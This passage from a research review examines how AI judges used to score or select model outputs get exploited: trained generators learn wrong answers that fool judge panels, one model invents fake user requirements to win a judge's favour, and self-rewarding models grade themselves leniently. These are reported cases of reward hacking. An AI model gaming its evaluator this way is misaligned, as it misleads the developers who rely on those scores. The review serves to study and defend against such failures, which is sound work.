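These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers.

Requiring three different judges to agree before accepting an answer did not work, because the judges had become too lenient. If their decisions had been independent, all three would have accepted 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57 = 47% of the wrong answers. Their mistakes overlapped, which raised the figure to 55%, barely below the 57% that Llama accepted alone. We can infer from Zhou's figures that the panel also accepted only 64% of correct answers, so its verdict was very weak evidence of whether an answer was right.

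Zhou explains the overlap by supposing that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, training that makes wrong answers more plausible will fool all three, and no voting rule that counts extra approvals in an answer's favour can reject the most plausible mistakes. This conclusion assumes that the judges have only plausibility in common, but the correlations between their mistakes were moderate (0.29 to 0.38), so they evidently responded to other things as well. Still, using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change.

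*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a similar finding that combining several trained reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. How well errors transfer between model families also varies. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), exploits that worked against two frozen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but exploits that worked against a third frozen judge hardly fooled it. A second judge may therefore catch some errors, but a developer would have to measure how many.

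More elaborate judging doesn't necessarily stop candidates from learning to mislead judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained against a judge that reasons before deciding. The model learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, which its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, tended to treat these requirements as real.

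### Making the judge answer first

The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself when it had room to reason, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it saw. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the answer on display influences the judge's own working. Several ways of prompting the same judge gave very different results on the wrong answers produced after training:

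- Asked to score the answer shown, it accepted 89%.
- Asked to solve the problem first, and to reject if uncertain, it accepted 71.9%.
- Required to write down its own final answer before any comparison, and allowed to accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%.
- Required to solve the problem without seeing the candidate's answer at all, it accepted about 1%.

The first three figures come from the 128-question subset, where 1.2% is about one wrong answer. The last comes from the full test set. The judge also accepted 97% of correct answers on that set, so it didn't get its low false-pass rate by rejecting nearly everything.

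A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-pass rate can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. In the second test the false-pass rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the judge wasn't working independently, despite instructions to do so.

The third test changed the order of steps, but it also replaced the judge's discretion with a matching rule, which may account for part of the drop from 71.9% to 1.2%. In the Gemma experiment, the independent solver also had thinking switched on and could write up to eight times as much as the ordinary judge. The remedy works in these tests, but they don't show that anchoring is the only cause.

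Zhou also used the solve-first verdict as the training reward. This stopped the inflation, and none of about 380 wrong answers passed, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task, its mistakes differ from the generator's, and the task has an answer that a program or judge can compare. In the coding experiment, making Qwen3-1.7B commit to its own solution slightly increased the gap, from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For Qwen3-8B the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. The remedy therefore protects least on problems that are hard for every available judge, which are also where candidates make the most mistakes.

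An essay, a research proposal or a system prompt has no single correct answer. Two good essays on one topic may share almost no sentences, so a judge that wrote its own essay first would have nothing definite to compare the candidates with. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or an executable test instead, but leaves this for future work. Zhang and Yang adapted the idea by asking judges to list a proposal's defects without scoring it, but they did not optimise proposals against those lists.

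### Revising without training

In many loops, the generator's weights stay fixed and it revises its last attempt using the judge's comments. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied such a loop on converting pictures of tables into HTML, a task with a known target. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced a first version and judged it without a reference, giving a score from 0 to 100 and a list of errors. It then revised the table seven times. A separate program scored how closely each version's structure and content matched the reference table, on a scale from 0 to 1.

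On 476 tables from financial reports, average quality fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed, but 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

Kim then tested whether the judge's scores could at least identify the best of the eight versions:

| Version kept | Change from first version, financial tables | Change from first version, varied documents |
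|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| True best | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, but on the financial tables a developer would have done better by ignoring the judge and keeping the first version. Ties were a large part of the problem, as they were in Landesberg's best-of-n tests. The judge gave equal scores to 49% of pairs of different versions of the financial tables, and to 42% of the pairs that clearly differed in quality. Accepting a revision only if it scored much higher didn't solve this, because on the financial tables every margin large enough to prevent an average loss also rejected every revision.

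A control experiment suggests that the decline came from how the model rewrote tables, rather than from candidates learning to please the judge. When Kim removed the judge's comments and asked the model only to improve the table, average quality on 99 tables fell by the same amount. The model often rewrote a correct structure in its usual style, for example by turning a label in the first column into a heading across the whole table. The judge sometimes recommended such changes, but the model also made them without that advice.

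Without any judge feedback, telling the model to preserve the structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it cut severe losses on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%, but did not raise average quality. The average decline is uncertain, and less well established than the difficulty of choosing the best version. A smaller decline disappeared when Kim reran part of the experiment. Some of the measured damage also reflects the reference tables' formatting conventions, so a human reader might not have minded it.

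*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' scores directly with human ratings of college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. The author rewrote each of 23 human-written essays five times in response to the judge's feedback, and three people rated every version.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which declined in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. It was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

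A second copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ratings. The shared conversation had therefore inflated the original judge's scores, even though its weights never changed. In Zhou's experiments, by contrast, the wrong answers fooled judges that saw them for the first time.

### A revision loop with little sign of exploitation

Zhang and Yang looked for the same problem in research proposals and did not find a large effect. They chose 40 proposals and had an unrelated model revise each one six times using feedback from a judge. The judges were stateless, so they had no memory of earlier rounds. For 20 of the proposals, they also created a control version using generic revision without the judge's feedback. They then rescored the results in fresh runs and had judges from another model family evaluate them.

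| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval | Size of effect ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after six rounds | +0.304 SD | 0.096 to 0.527 | – |
| Extra gain from judge feedback over generic revision | +0.062 SD | −0.174 to 0.302 | 0.262 SD or more |
| Excess of the score in the loop over a fresh score | −0.075 points | −0.300 to 0.150 | 0.275 points or more |

The proposals' scores improved, but revision using the judge's feedback raised them little more than generic revision did. The last row also shows no sign that lucky scores during the loop inflated the result. In an interim analysis of nine proposals, the judge's feedback seemed to make a significant difference, but that difference disappeared in the full sample.

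These limits restrict how large an effect could be but don't prove that there is none. Zhang and Yang say a judge-specific gain of 0.10 to 0.25 SD would still be compatible with their data. They also chose the limits from the data rather than deciding beforehand what size of effect would matter.

The second row is also only limited evidence against exploitation. It compares the two kinds of revision using judges from outside the loop. If the feedback had improved the proposals' scores only with the original judge, this comparison would show a difference near zero. The comparison does make it unlikely that the feedback made the proposals much worse by the outside judges' standards. But those judges could share the original judge's blind spots, as Zhou's did, and the experiment had no answer key or new human ratings to reveal this.

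Several differences could explain why Zhou found a large effect and Zhang and Yang did not. Zhou's training changed the generator's weights using many accepted and rejected answers, so a wrong answer that the judge accepted on one question could influence the answers to all the others. Zhang and Yang's reviser was not trained, and it revised each proposal for only six rounds. Zhou also chose a setting in which about 80% of answers were wrong, whereas a proposal can improve in many ways that most judges would recognise. The contrast with Pan and colleagues is easier to explain, because a stateless judge has no shared conversation to influence it.

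A longer loop could still accumulate a bias too small for this experiment to detect. A judge-specific gain of 0.10 SD every six rounds would be within Zhang and Yang's limits, but if it continued, it would reach one standard deviation after 60 rounds.

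## What happens when judge and candidates change together?

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as candidates learn to exploit it. An obvious remedy is to keep updating the judge, but when both change, the loop's own scores no longer show whether the candidates are improving.

Suppose a judge's average score equals the candidates' average quality plus the judge's leniency, and the score rises from 6 in round 1 to 7 in round 2. All three of these histories fit:

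| What happened | Quality, rounds 1 and 2 | Leniency, rounds 1 and 2 | Round 1 candidates, rescored by the round 2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidates improved | 5, 6 | 1, 1 | 6 |
| The judge became more lenient | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 7 |
| The candidates got worse and the judge became much more lenient | 5, 4 | 1, 3 | 8 |

The change in the recorded score is the change in quality plus the change in the judge's leniency, so the recorded scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. A flat score is just as ambiguous, because a stricter judge can hide real progress. Rescoring the old candidates separates the three histories here only because the example assumes the judge is equally lenient towards old and new candidates. If the new judge overrates the new candidates' style, rescoring the old ones will not reveal it.

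### The Red Queen effect

Researchers in evolutionary computation met this problem in the 1990s, when they evolved two populations against each other. They named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in place. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) studied simulated pursuers and evaders. A pursuer's fitness depends on the evaders it meets, so both populations can improve while fitness stays flat, and fitness can rise without any lasting improvement. Cliff and Miller therefore tested current individuals against opponents from earlier generations. If a pursuer catches today's evaders but not those of 50 generations ago, it has lost an ability, and its current fitness would not reveal the loss.

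Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, simplified the contest until the candidates were just numbers. The researchers could see each candidate's true quality, but selection depended only on how it did against a sample of opponents. They described three ways for such a system to fail:

- **Lost gradient.** If every candidate beats every opponent, all the scores are equal and selection has nothing to work with. A judge that gives everything full marks has the same effect.
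- **Overspecialisation.** If candidates have several qualities but their opponents test only one, the others can decay unnoticed.
- **Cycling.** Suppose each candidate has two numbers, and a contest depends only on the position where the two candidates are closest. Then (2, 9) beats (6, 8), which beats (3, 6), which beats (2, 9). A population can go round this circle and win at every step without getting better.

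In these games one side gains when the other loses, so neither has a reason to be lenient. An automated judge, however, usually gains nothing by rejecting a candidate. If one model plays both roles, grading more leniently can raise its scores as effectively as writing better answers.

### One model in both roles

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) made this arrangement well known. Training starts from a model that has learned from human-written answers and from model-written judgments that agreed with human rankings. Each round then has four steps:

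- The model writes several answers to each new prompt.
- The same model scores each answer out of 5, following a written scoring guide.
- The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, and training makes the better-scoring one more likely.
- The trained model replaces the old one as both author and judge.

Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also improved slightly. But its answers more than doubled in average length, and automated judges of that period tended to favour long answers, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement.

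The rounds trained the model to answer but not to judge. To fix this, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added a third role, the "meta-judge". The model writes several judgments of the same answer, compares them in pairs, and trains on the ones it prefers. With Llama 3 8B and a rule to limit length, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

Wu and colleagues also reported that the judge's scores shifted towards the top of the scale, and that the meta-judge was sensitive to the order of the judgments and tended to prefer the one with the higher score. This preference is a plausible cause of the inflation, since it rewards lenient judging. High scores on a five-point scale also produce ties, which weaken selection in the way Watson and Pollack described.

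A later variant, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, freezes a small judge and trains a separate model to write the criteria for each question. Training rewards that model when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. The method uses no human labels or stronger teacher, and all the pairs come from the answering model's output. The standard the judge applies can still change even though its weights are frozen, because the model writing the criteria is being trained.

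### Does retraining the judge on fresh labels help?

Self-rewarding loops get no new human judgments after the start, whereas in iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the current generator's answers in every round. A new reward model is trained on those comparisons and then used to train the generator.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models. A much larger reward model supplied the gold scores in place of people, as in the original overoptimisation experiments. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

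Retraining reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance if the generator had restarted from its original version each round. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

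Training each reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best. This gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which would probably have helped even without fresh examples. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also led to much better results than the first reward model did, so fresh examples evidently helped too.

When each round continued from the previous generator instead of restarting, the generator did not recover from overoptimisation, even with a retrained judge. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A selection loop that corrects its judge but keeps building on the old winner could have the same problem.

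The experiments used small models and simulated preferences, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The improvement also depended on new labels from outside the loop, so it doesn't show that a model can keep its own judging accurate.

### A toy loop that can be measured exactly

Nobody can measure the true quality of every answer a language model could give. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a setting small enough to measure it for every candidate. A candidate is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so only 8⁴ = 4,096 candidates exist, and each has a fixed true quality. One small neural network generates sequences and another judges them. At first, the judge's scores partly agree with true quality. The judge then trains on the generator's output while the generator trains on the judge's scores.

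True quality rose in the first iteration and then almost stopped improving, while the judge's scores for the generator's output kept rising. The judge's alignment, meaning the rank correlation between its scores and true quality, fell. By the third iteration the generator was producing nearly the same sequence every time. Sarr then tried several changes to the loop:

| Condition | Final true quality | Final judge alignment |
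|---|---|---|
| Judge trains with the generator (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per 10 generator updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates plus correction with some true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuous correction with true labels | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen judge stayed much better aligned than the baseline judge, yet quality ended almost as low. Sarr also blames the loss of variety among the candidates, which leaves later rounds with little to choose from. Slower updates preserved variety for longer and helped more than any other single practical change. The best pace must therefore lie somewhere between the baseline's and that of a frozen judge, which never updates.

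Sarr calls the correction with true labels a toy version of meta-rewarding, but meta-rewarding uses only the model's own judgments, so the result supports external correction, not meta-rewarding. The correction also added just 0.065 to the result of slower updates alone. Sarr used only five random seeds for the baseline and reported the best of several settings for each method, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, inflated by picking the best setting (the winner's curse).

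Because the measurements are exact, the gap between rising scores and flat quality can't be a sampling error. The toy setup proves that this failure can occur without human language or the familiar judge biases. It can't show how often the failure occurs in large models, or whether one judge update in ten would suit them, because they have far more possible outputs and start with much more knowledge.

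### Judges that evolve against an anchor

Several recent systems let the judge change but check it against trusted labels. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a scoring program alongside an agent's skill library. The program combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The loop favours scoring programs that agree with ten reference items, and uses consensus over unlabelled outputs. A separate anchor, which the loop never reads, serves as an audit.

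In tests on code generation, database queries and report writing, the system retained 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with ground truth or, where none existed, the best available rubric. If ground truth had raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, for example, retaining 88% would mean reaching 58.8%. Without the anchor guards, the scoring program collapsed into a "vacuous detector".

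The anchor did not prevent every exploit. In report writing, the evolved skills exploited the rubric until an independent judge detected the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then chose the evolved reports over the originals in 77% of pairs that had a winner. *Who Grades the Grader?* therefore supports combining a small anchor with outside audits, but gives little reason to think that ten labels alone are enough.

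*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen judge scores every candidate while challenger judges compete on a labelled anchor set. At the end of the epoch, the program promotes a challenger only if it beats the current judge on that set. It then erases every stored score that depended on the old judge, to avoid comparing scores from different judges.

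Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on bad promotions. Let Q be a judge's true score on the anchor, and suppose every measured score is within η of the true one. Then

Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η

With measurements accurate to 3 points, a replacement judge can score at most 6 points worse on the anchor. The limit doesn't apply elsewhere, so a judge could keep its anchor score while becoming worse on a new style of candidate. To reduce that risk, some experiments also reward new judges for rejecting work that the old judge accepted. That can correct leniency, but it may also reward judges for rejecting good work.

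On held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the resulting agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The difference was smaller on Polyglot, another coding benchmark, at 71.7% against 69.9%. These scores came from executable tests, so they don't depend on the evolving judge. In paper writing, acceptance rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the reviewers were AI agents, so this is weaker evidence that the papers improved.

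In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried co-evolution without labels. Their judge uses tools to inspect an agent's work, and a fixed reviewer accepts a new version of the judge only if it prefers that version's findings in both presentation orders.

| Condition | Workflow tasks passed | Banking tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and judge both evolve | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Only the agent evolves | 35.4% | 47.1% |
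| Both evolve, but the judge doesn't actively inspect the work | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Search uses true benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the judge evolve added 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The standard deviation across three runs was about 2 points, so either gain could be due to chance, although Lin and colleagues also report a gain on a third set of tasks. Active inspection made a slightly larger difference. The last row suggests that missing labels still reduce performance, but that search used a different method, so the gap doesn't measure the labels' effect exactly.

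*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge in odd rounds and the agent in even rounds, because changing both at once would make it hard to tell which change had an effect. Alternating doesn't remove this ambiguity over longer periods, since both have changed after two rounds. By default, *DUET* also uses a labelled validation set to choose which versions to keep, though the paper reports comparable performance without it.

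### Evolving the judge first

A developer can avoid changing the judge and candidates together by improving the judge first. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, do this for agent programs, the code that controls how a model uses tools and handles failures. They evolve a judge on runs with known rewards, then freeze it and use it to guide the evolution of programs on new tasks.

The main test used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The judge first developed on clothing purchases, then guided programs that bought other products. The table shows each method's average result on unseen tasks across five searches, all starting from an unevolved program.

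| Source of guidance | Reward (out of 1) | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Program-writing model's own scores | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Evolved, frozen judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

Most of the advantage came from better feedback during the search. If the fixed-rubric searches had always picked their best program at the end, the reward gap on the tasks used for adaptation would have shrunk by only about 10%. When the searches started from programs already optimised on clothing, the evolved judge's advantage on unseen tasks fell to 0.025 (0.695 against 0.670 for the fixed rubric).

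Once the judge is frozen, candidates can exploit it as they can any fixed judge. The evolved judge's average error was 0.168 on programs from the fixed-rubric searches and 0.184 on programs from its own searches, while the fixed-rubric judge's error was almost the same on both sets. The evolved judge's higher error on programs from its own searches could be an early sign that they were adapting to it, although it still picked the best available program at the end of every search. The scoring rule was the same for clothing and other products, so the experiment doesn't test a judge whose standard needs to change.

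In PushT, where a program pushes a block onto a target, the evolved judge recovered the exact scoring rule from the positions available to it. With this judge, programs covered 77% of the target on average, compared with 62% under the fixed-rubric judge. The accurate judge improved the search, but full coverage still depended on the generator producing better candidates.

### Does a judge's influence carry over to new tasks?

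An agent that adapts to a judge on one kind of task may carry the resulting habits to another. Liu (2026) calls this preference coupling in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. *EPC* (2026) turns that paper's method into a measurement protocol, but its main results repeat Liu's, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The experiments call real language models, but the agent that learns is a simple simulation. It has 11 prompt prefixes, each with a weight, and each round works as follows:

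- A program picks a prefix at random, favouring those with higher weights.
- A DeepSeek model answers a task twice, once with that prefix and once with a standard "step by step" prefix.
- The judge picks the better answer. A win adds 0.08 to the chosen prefix's weight and a loss subtracts 0.04, after which the program rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

One agent trains on visual tasks alone, and another trains on text tasks before the visual ones. The coupling coefficient measures how far apart their final weights are:

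γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ ÷ ‖w(visual only)‖

A γ of 0 means the earlier text training made no difference, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. With GPT-4o as judge, γ averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly 0 in all eight runs of a repeat in June.

Liu attributes the change to a silent update of GPT-4o, but further runs on 27 June with the same named version again gave strong coupling (1.254 over five runs). An exact zero is also suspicious, because the program picks prefixes at random, so two agents should rarely finish with identical weights. More likely, the weights never changed, perhaps because the program couldn't read the judge's replies. The protocol excludes unreadable replies from the weight updates. In a separate GPT-4o test, accuracy and weight concentration were both zero, and Liu discarded that result as a data artifact. The calls also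 went through third-party gateways, and *EPC* notes that nobody had repeated the GPT-4o measurements directly with OpenAI.

The strong results are hard to interpret too. Liu used only 16 tasks, and most conditions replaced images with text. The prefixes barely affected what the answers contained, since two answers written with the same prefix were about as similar as two written with different ones (0.066 versus 0.061). The reference template in *EPC* shows the judge only the first 300 characters of each answer, names the prefix used to write it and always puts the step-by-step answer second. The judge's choices could therefore reflect the name, the opening lines or the position. Random choices would also separate the agents' weights, and the formula for γ doesn't subtract that effect.

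In a follow-up, *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu (2026) scaled each weight change by the judge's confidence, which reduced γ by 20% to 49% in five runs. Smaller weight changes alone could bring the final weights closer together, so this doesn't yet show that the judge's preferences had less influence. Together, these experiments show that a simple agent's habits can depend on its training history, but they don't reliably estimate how strong this effect is in working systems.

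### When a whole field adapts to a judge

Judges and candidates can also adapt to each other without anyone training them together. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this could happen in search and question-answering research:

- Researchers find that a judge agrees with people on a set of existing systems, few of which use such a judge internally.
- Developers then build similar judges into their systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data.
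- The new systems produce more of what the judge recognises as good, so its scores partly measure how closely each system follows the judge.
- Researchers may then mistake worse systems for better ones and adopt them.

The old evidence of agreement was accurate for a population of systems that no longer exists. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 would then get a perfect score regardless of its quality.

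Building a judge into a system can still improve it. Reordering search results with the Umbrela judge improved several systems, according to human assessors. The problem arises when the same judge, or a similar one, also measures the improvement, as happened when Umbrela graded results it had reordered.

Dietz argues that ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts can't solve this problem permanently, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz instead proposes collecting new human judgments of current systems in every evaluation cycle. Developers can already imitate human preferences to some extent by training reward models on them, but a model trained on old judgments can't include people's verdicts on systems that didn't exist yet.

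This position paper doesn't measure how far the spiral has gone, but it suggests testing whether judges become worse at separating the best systems as more of those systems use judges internally.

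## How does a biased judge affect what is kept and what is discarded?

Most of the experiments so far concern choosing a new candidate. A loop that stores candidates must also decide each round which old ones to keep, and a judge's bias affects that decision differently. A judge that is equally lenient towards every candidate doesn't change which one wins. But a program usually decides whether to keep a stored candidate by comparing its record with a fixed cut-off, so the same leniency can lead it to keep one that should be discarded.

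The standard for adding a candidate can also be much stricter than the standard for keeping it. *SkillMentor* (2026), a system that writes corrective skills for an agent, adds a new skill to its library only if the skill's measured gain exceeds 0.5, and removes an old one only if fewer than 5% of the tasks that used it succeeded. A skill added after a lucky test can therefore stay for a long time.

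### How a skill library works

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, describe a skill library that one language model runs by itself. The model's weights never change, so whatever it learns has to be in the library. Each round works as follows:

- The model picks a stored skill for each task, or none.
- It attempts the task with that skill in its prompt, and a grader records a pass or a fail.
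- The model reviews failures on the training tasks and labels the kind of mistake in each one.
- When at least three failures show the same kind of mistake, the model may write a new skill about avoiding it.
- A curator program retires skills with poor records.

The curator measures a skill's record by

net success = (successes − failures) ÷ trials

The curator retires a skill that has had at least 100 trials and has a net success of −0.10 or lower, meaning at most 45% of its trials succeeded. The library is also capped at 50 active skills. If a new skill would exceed the cap, the curator evicts the skill with the lowest net success.

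Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested eight changes to this system in *Library Drift*. They use "library drift" to mean that a library's skills make the model perform worse than it would with no skills. The tasks were 100 Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. Each version ran three times, for 100 rounds each time. The gain is the average success rate in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten.

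| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end | Retired skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | +0.328 | 50 | 89 |
| Skills written but never used | +0.002 | 42 | 15 |
| Top search result always used | +0.077 | 42 | 69 |
| No guide to writing skills | +0.187 | 50 | 84 |
| Hasty retirement | −0.019 | 2 | 51 |
| Similar failure labels not merged | +0.374 | 50 | 76 |
| No check for skills that cover the same problem | +0.363 | 50 | 94 |
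| Cap of 100 skills | +0.317 | 100 | 55 |
| Writing guide revised every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 | 131 |

With the standard system, success on the test problems rose from 26% at the start to 58% in the last ten rounds. The gain disappeared when the curator could retire a skill after as few as 20 trials if its success rate was 50% or less. Bad luck probably explains some of the losses. A skill that succeeds 60% of the time has a 24% chance of succeeding in 10 or fewer of its first 20 trials, but only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in 45 or fewer of its first 100.

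Zhang, Cui and colleagues call hasty retirement actively harmful. However, a loss of 0.019 amounts to less than one of the 40 test problems, so the evidence that the library stopped helping is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The researchers also didn't test a version without retirement or one without a cap. Their tests therefore show that hasty retirement can stop a library from helping, but not how much a sensible retirement rule improves results.

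Unit tests graded these programs, and good unit tests rarely pass a wrong one. An LLM judge would pass wrong programs more often.

### How judge error changes retirement

The pass-rate formula from Zhou's experiments also applies to the record of a single skill. If p is the share of tasks on which the skill really succeeds, β the judge's false-pass rate and α its false-fail rate, then

apparent success rate = β + (1 − α − β)·p

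Suppose the curator retires skills that appear to succeed less than half the time. The table applies the formula to a skill with a true success rate of 0.3, which the curator should retire. The last column shows the true success rate below which the curator retires a skill, given plenty of data. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Judge's errors | Apparent success when p = 0.3 | Curator retires skills with p below |
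|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| α = 0.2 and β = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.3 only | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| α = 0.3 only | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| β = 0.5 only | 0.65 | 0 (retires nothing) |

Symmetric errors pull every apparent success rate towards 50% but leave it on the same side, so the curator is sure to retire the right skills only if the cut-off is 50%. With Ratchet's cut-off of 45%, the same errors would make the curator keep skills that succeed between 42% and 45% of the time.

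When a judge's only errors are false passes, it raises the apparent success rate of bad skills more than that of good ones, because bad skills produce more failures for it to miss. Once the false-pass rate β reaches 0.5, even a skill that always fails appears to succeed half the time, and the curator retires nothing, however much data it receives.

More data can make the outcome worse. At β = 0.3, the apparent rate of 0.51 is so close to the cut-off that a curator checking after 100 trials would retire the skill by luck 38% of the time. After 10,000 trials, that chance falls to about 2%. Confidence bounds don't solve the problem either. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes a skill as harmful only when the upper confidence bound on its utility is below zero. This protects good skills from unlucky samples, but if a lenient judge supplied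 the results, the bound would converge on an inflated value.

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every skill, which is optimistic. Suppose two skills both succeed 30% of the time. The judge passes 10% of the first skill's failures, which are obvious, and 40% of the second's, which look polished. Their apparent success rates are 37% and 58%, so the curator keeps only the second. Over many rounds, this selects for skills whose failures the judge misses.

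*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's ability to solve a task limits how well it can evaluate answers, so a library may be worst at discarding bad skills for its hardest tasks.

### Retirement that stops unnoticed

In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how judge errors affect retirement. They deliberately corrupted a deterministic grader's verdicts, which isolated the effect of the errors. The main test used report writing, with code generation as a cross-check.

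Retirement still worked under symmetric noise, but it stopped working once false passes exceeded a sharp threshold, no matter how much data was available. Both results match the calculation. The problem was more widespread than the illustration's limit of β = 0.5 might suggest, because only graders with almost no false passes avoided it.

One likely reason is that β must reach 0.5 for a judge to keep a skill that always fails, but most bad skills succeed some of the time. With Ratchet's cut-off, a skill that succeeds 40% of the time is kept once β exceeds about 8%. For comparison, the judge that helps manage the skill library in *EvoSpatial* (2026) had an unsupported-acceptance rate of 9% for skills. In Sun and colleagues' tests of computer-use agents, the most accurate judge passed 30% of the failures on hard runs.

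A library with a size cap keeps discarding skills to make room for new ones even after retirement has stopped, which can hide the problem. Zhang, Cui and colleagues therefore separated these evictions from real retirement.

In *Library Drift*, the standard system made about 10,000 attempts and used a skill on about 73% of the test tasks. If it used skills equally often in training, it used them about 7,300 times, enough for at most 73 skills to reach the 100 trials that retirement requires. In that case, at least 16 of the 89 "retired" skills must have been removed for another reason, presumably the cap.

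Eviction can partly substitute for retirement. Errors that are the same for every skill don't change the order of the apparent success rates, so the lowest scorer is still likely to be among the worst. But they bring the rates closer together, so more evictions depend on chance. The curator also evicts a skill only when a new one needs the space, and it then removes the lowest scorer even if every skill in the library is useful.

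Average quality did not reliably reveal the failure in *The Blind Curator*. It fell only where the false passes also kept the agent from gaining new skills, and otherwise held steady. This could happen in a system such as Ratchet, which needs three similar failures before it writes a skill. If a mistake occurs four times and the judge passes 30% of failures, the agent has a 65% chance of seeing at least three of the four. If the judge passes 60% of failures, the chance drops to 18%.

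When new skills keep arriving, the average can hide a few bad ones. Suppose 73% of tasks are split equally among 50 skills, and one skill lowers success on its tasks by 30 percentage points. The overall success rate falls by only 0.4 points, while the score from one round of 40 problems has a standard deviation of about 7 points from chance alone. If the lenient judge is also used to measure average quality, it will count some of the failures the bad skill causes as successes.

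### Testing a judge with known defects

*The Blind Curator* proposes a "defect-injection audit" that requires few resources and lets operators check, before deployment, which side of the threshold their judge is on. In general, such a test involves damaging good work in known ways and counting how often the judge still passes it.

For example, an operator might remove a required section from each of 50 sound reports and find that the judge still passes 20 of them. The estimated false-pass rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. The estimate is rough, but even if the true rate is 28%, a skill that succeeds only 30% of the time would stay above Ratchet's cut-off. The operator therefore has enough evidence not to rely on this judge to decide which skills to retire.

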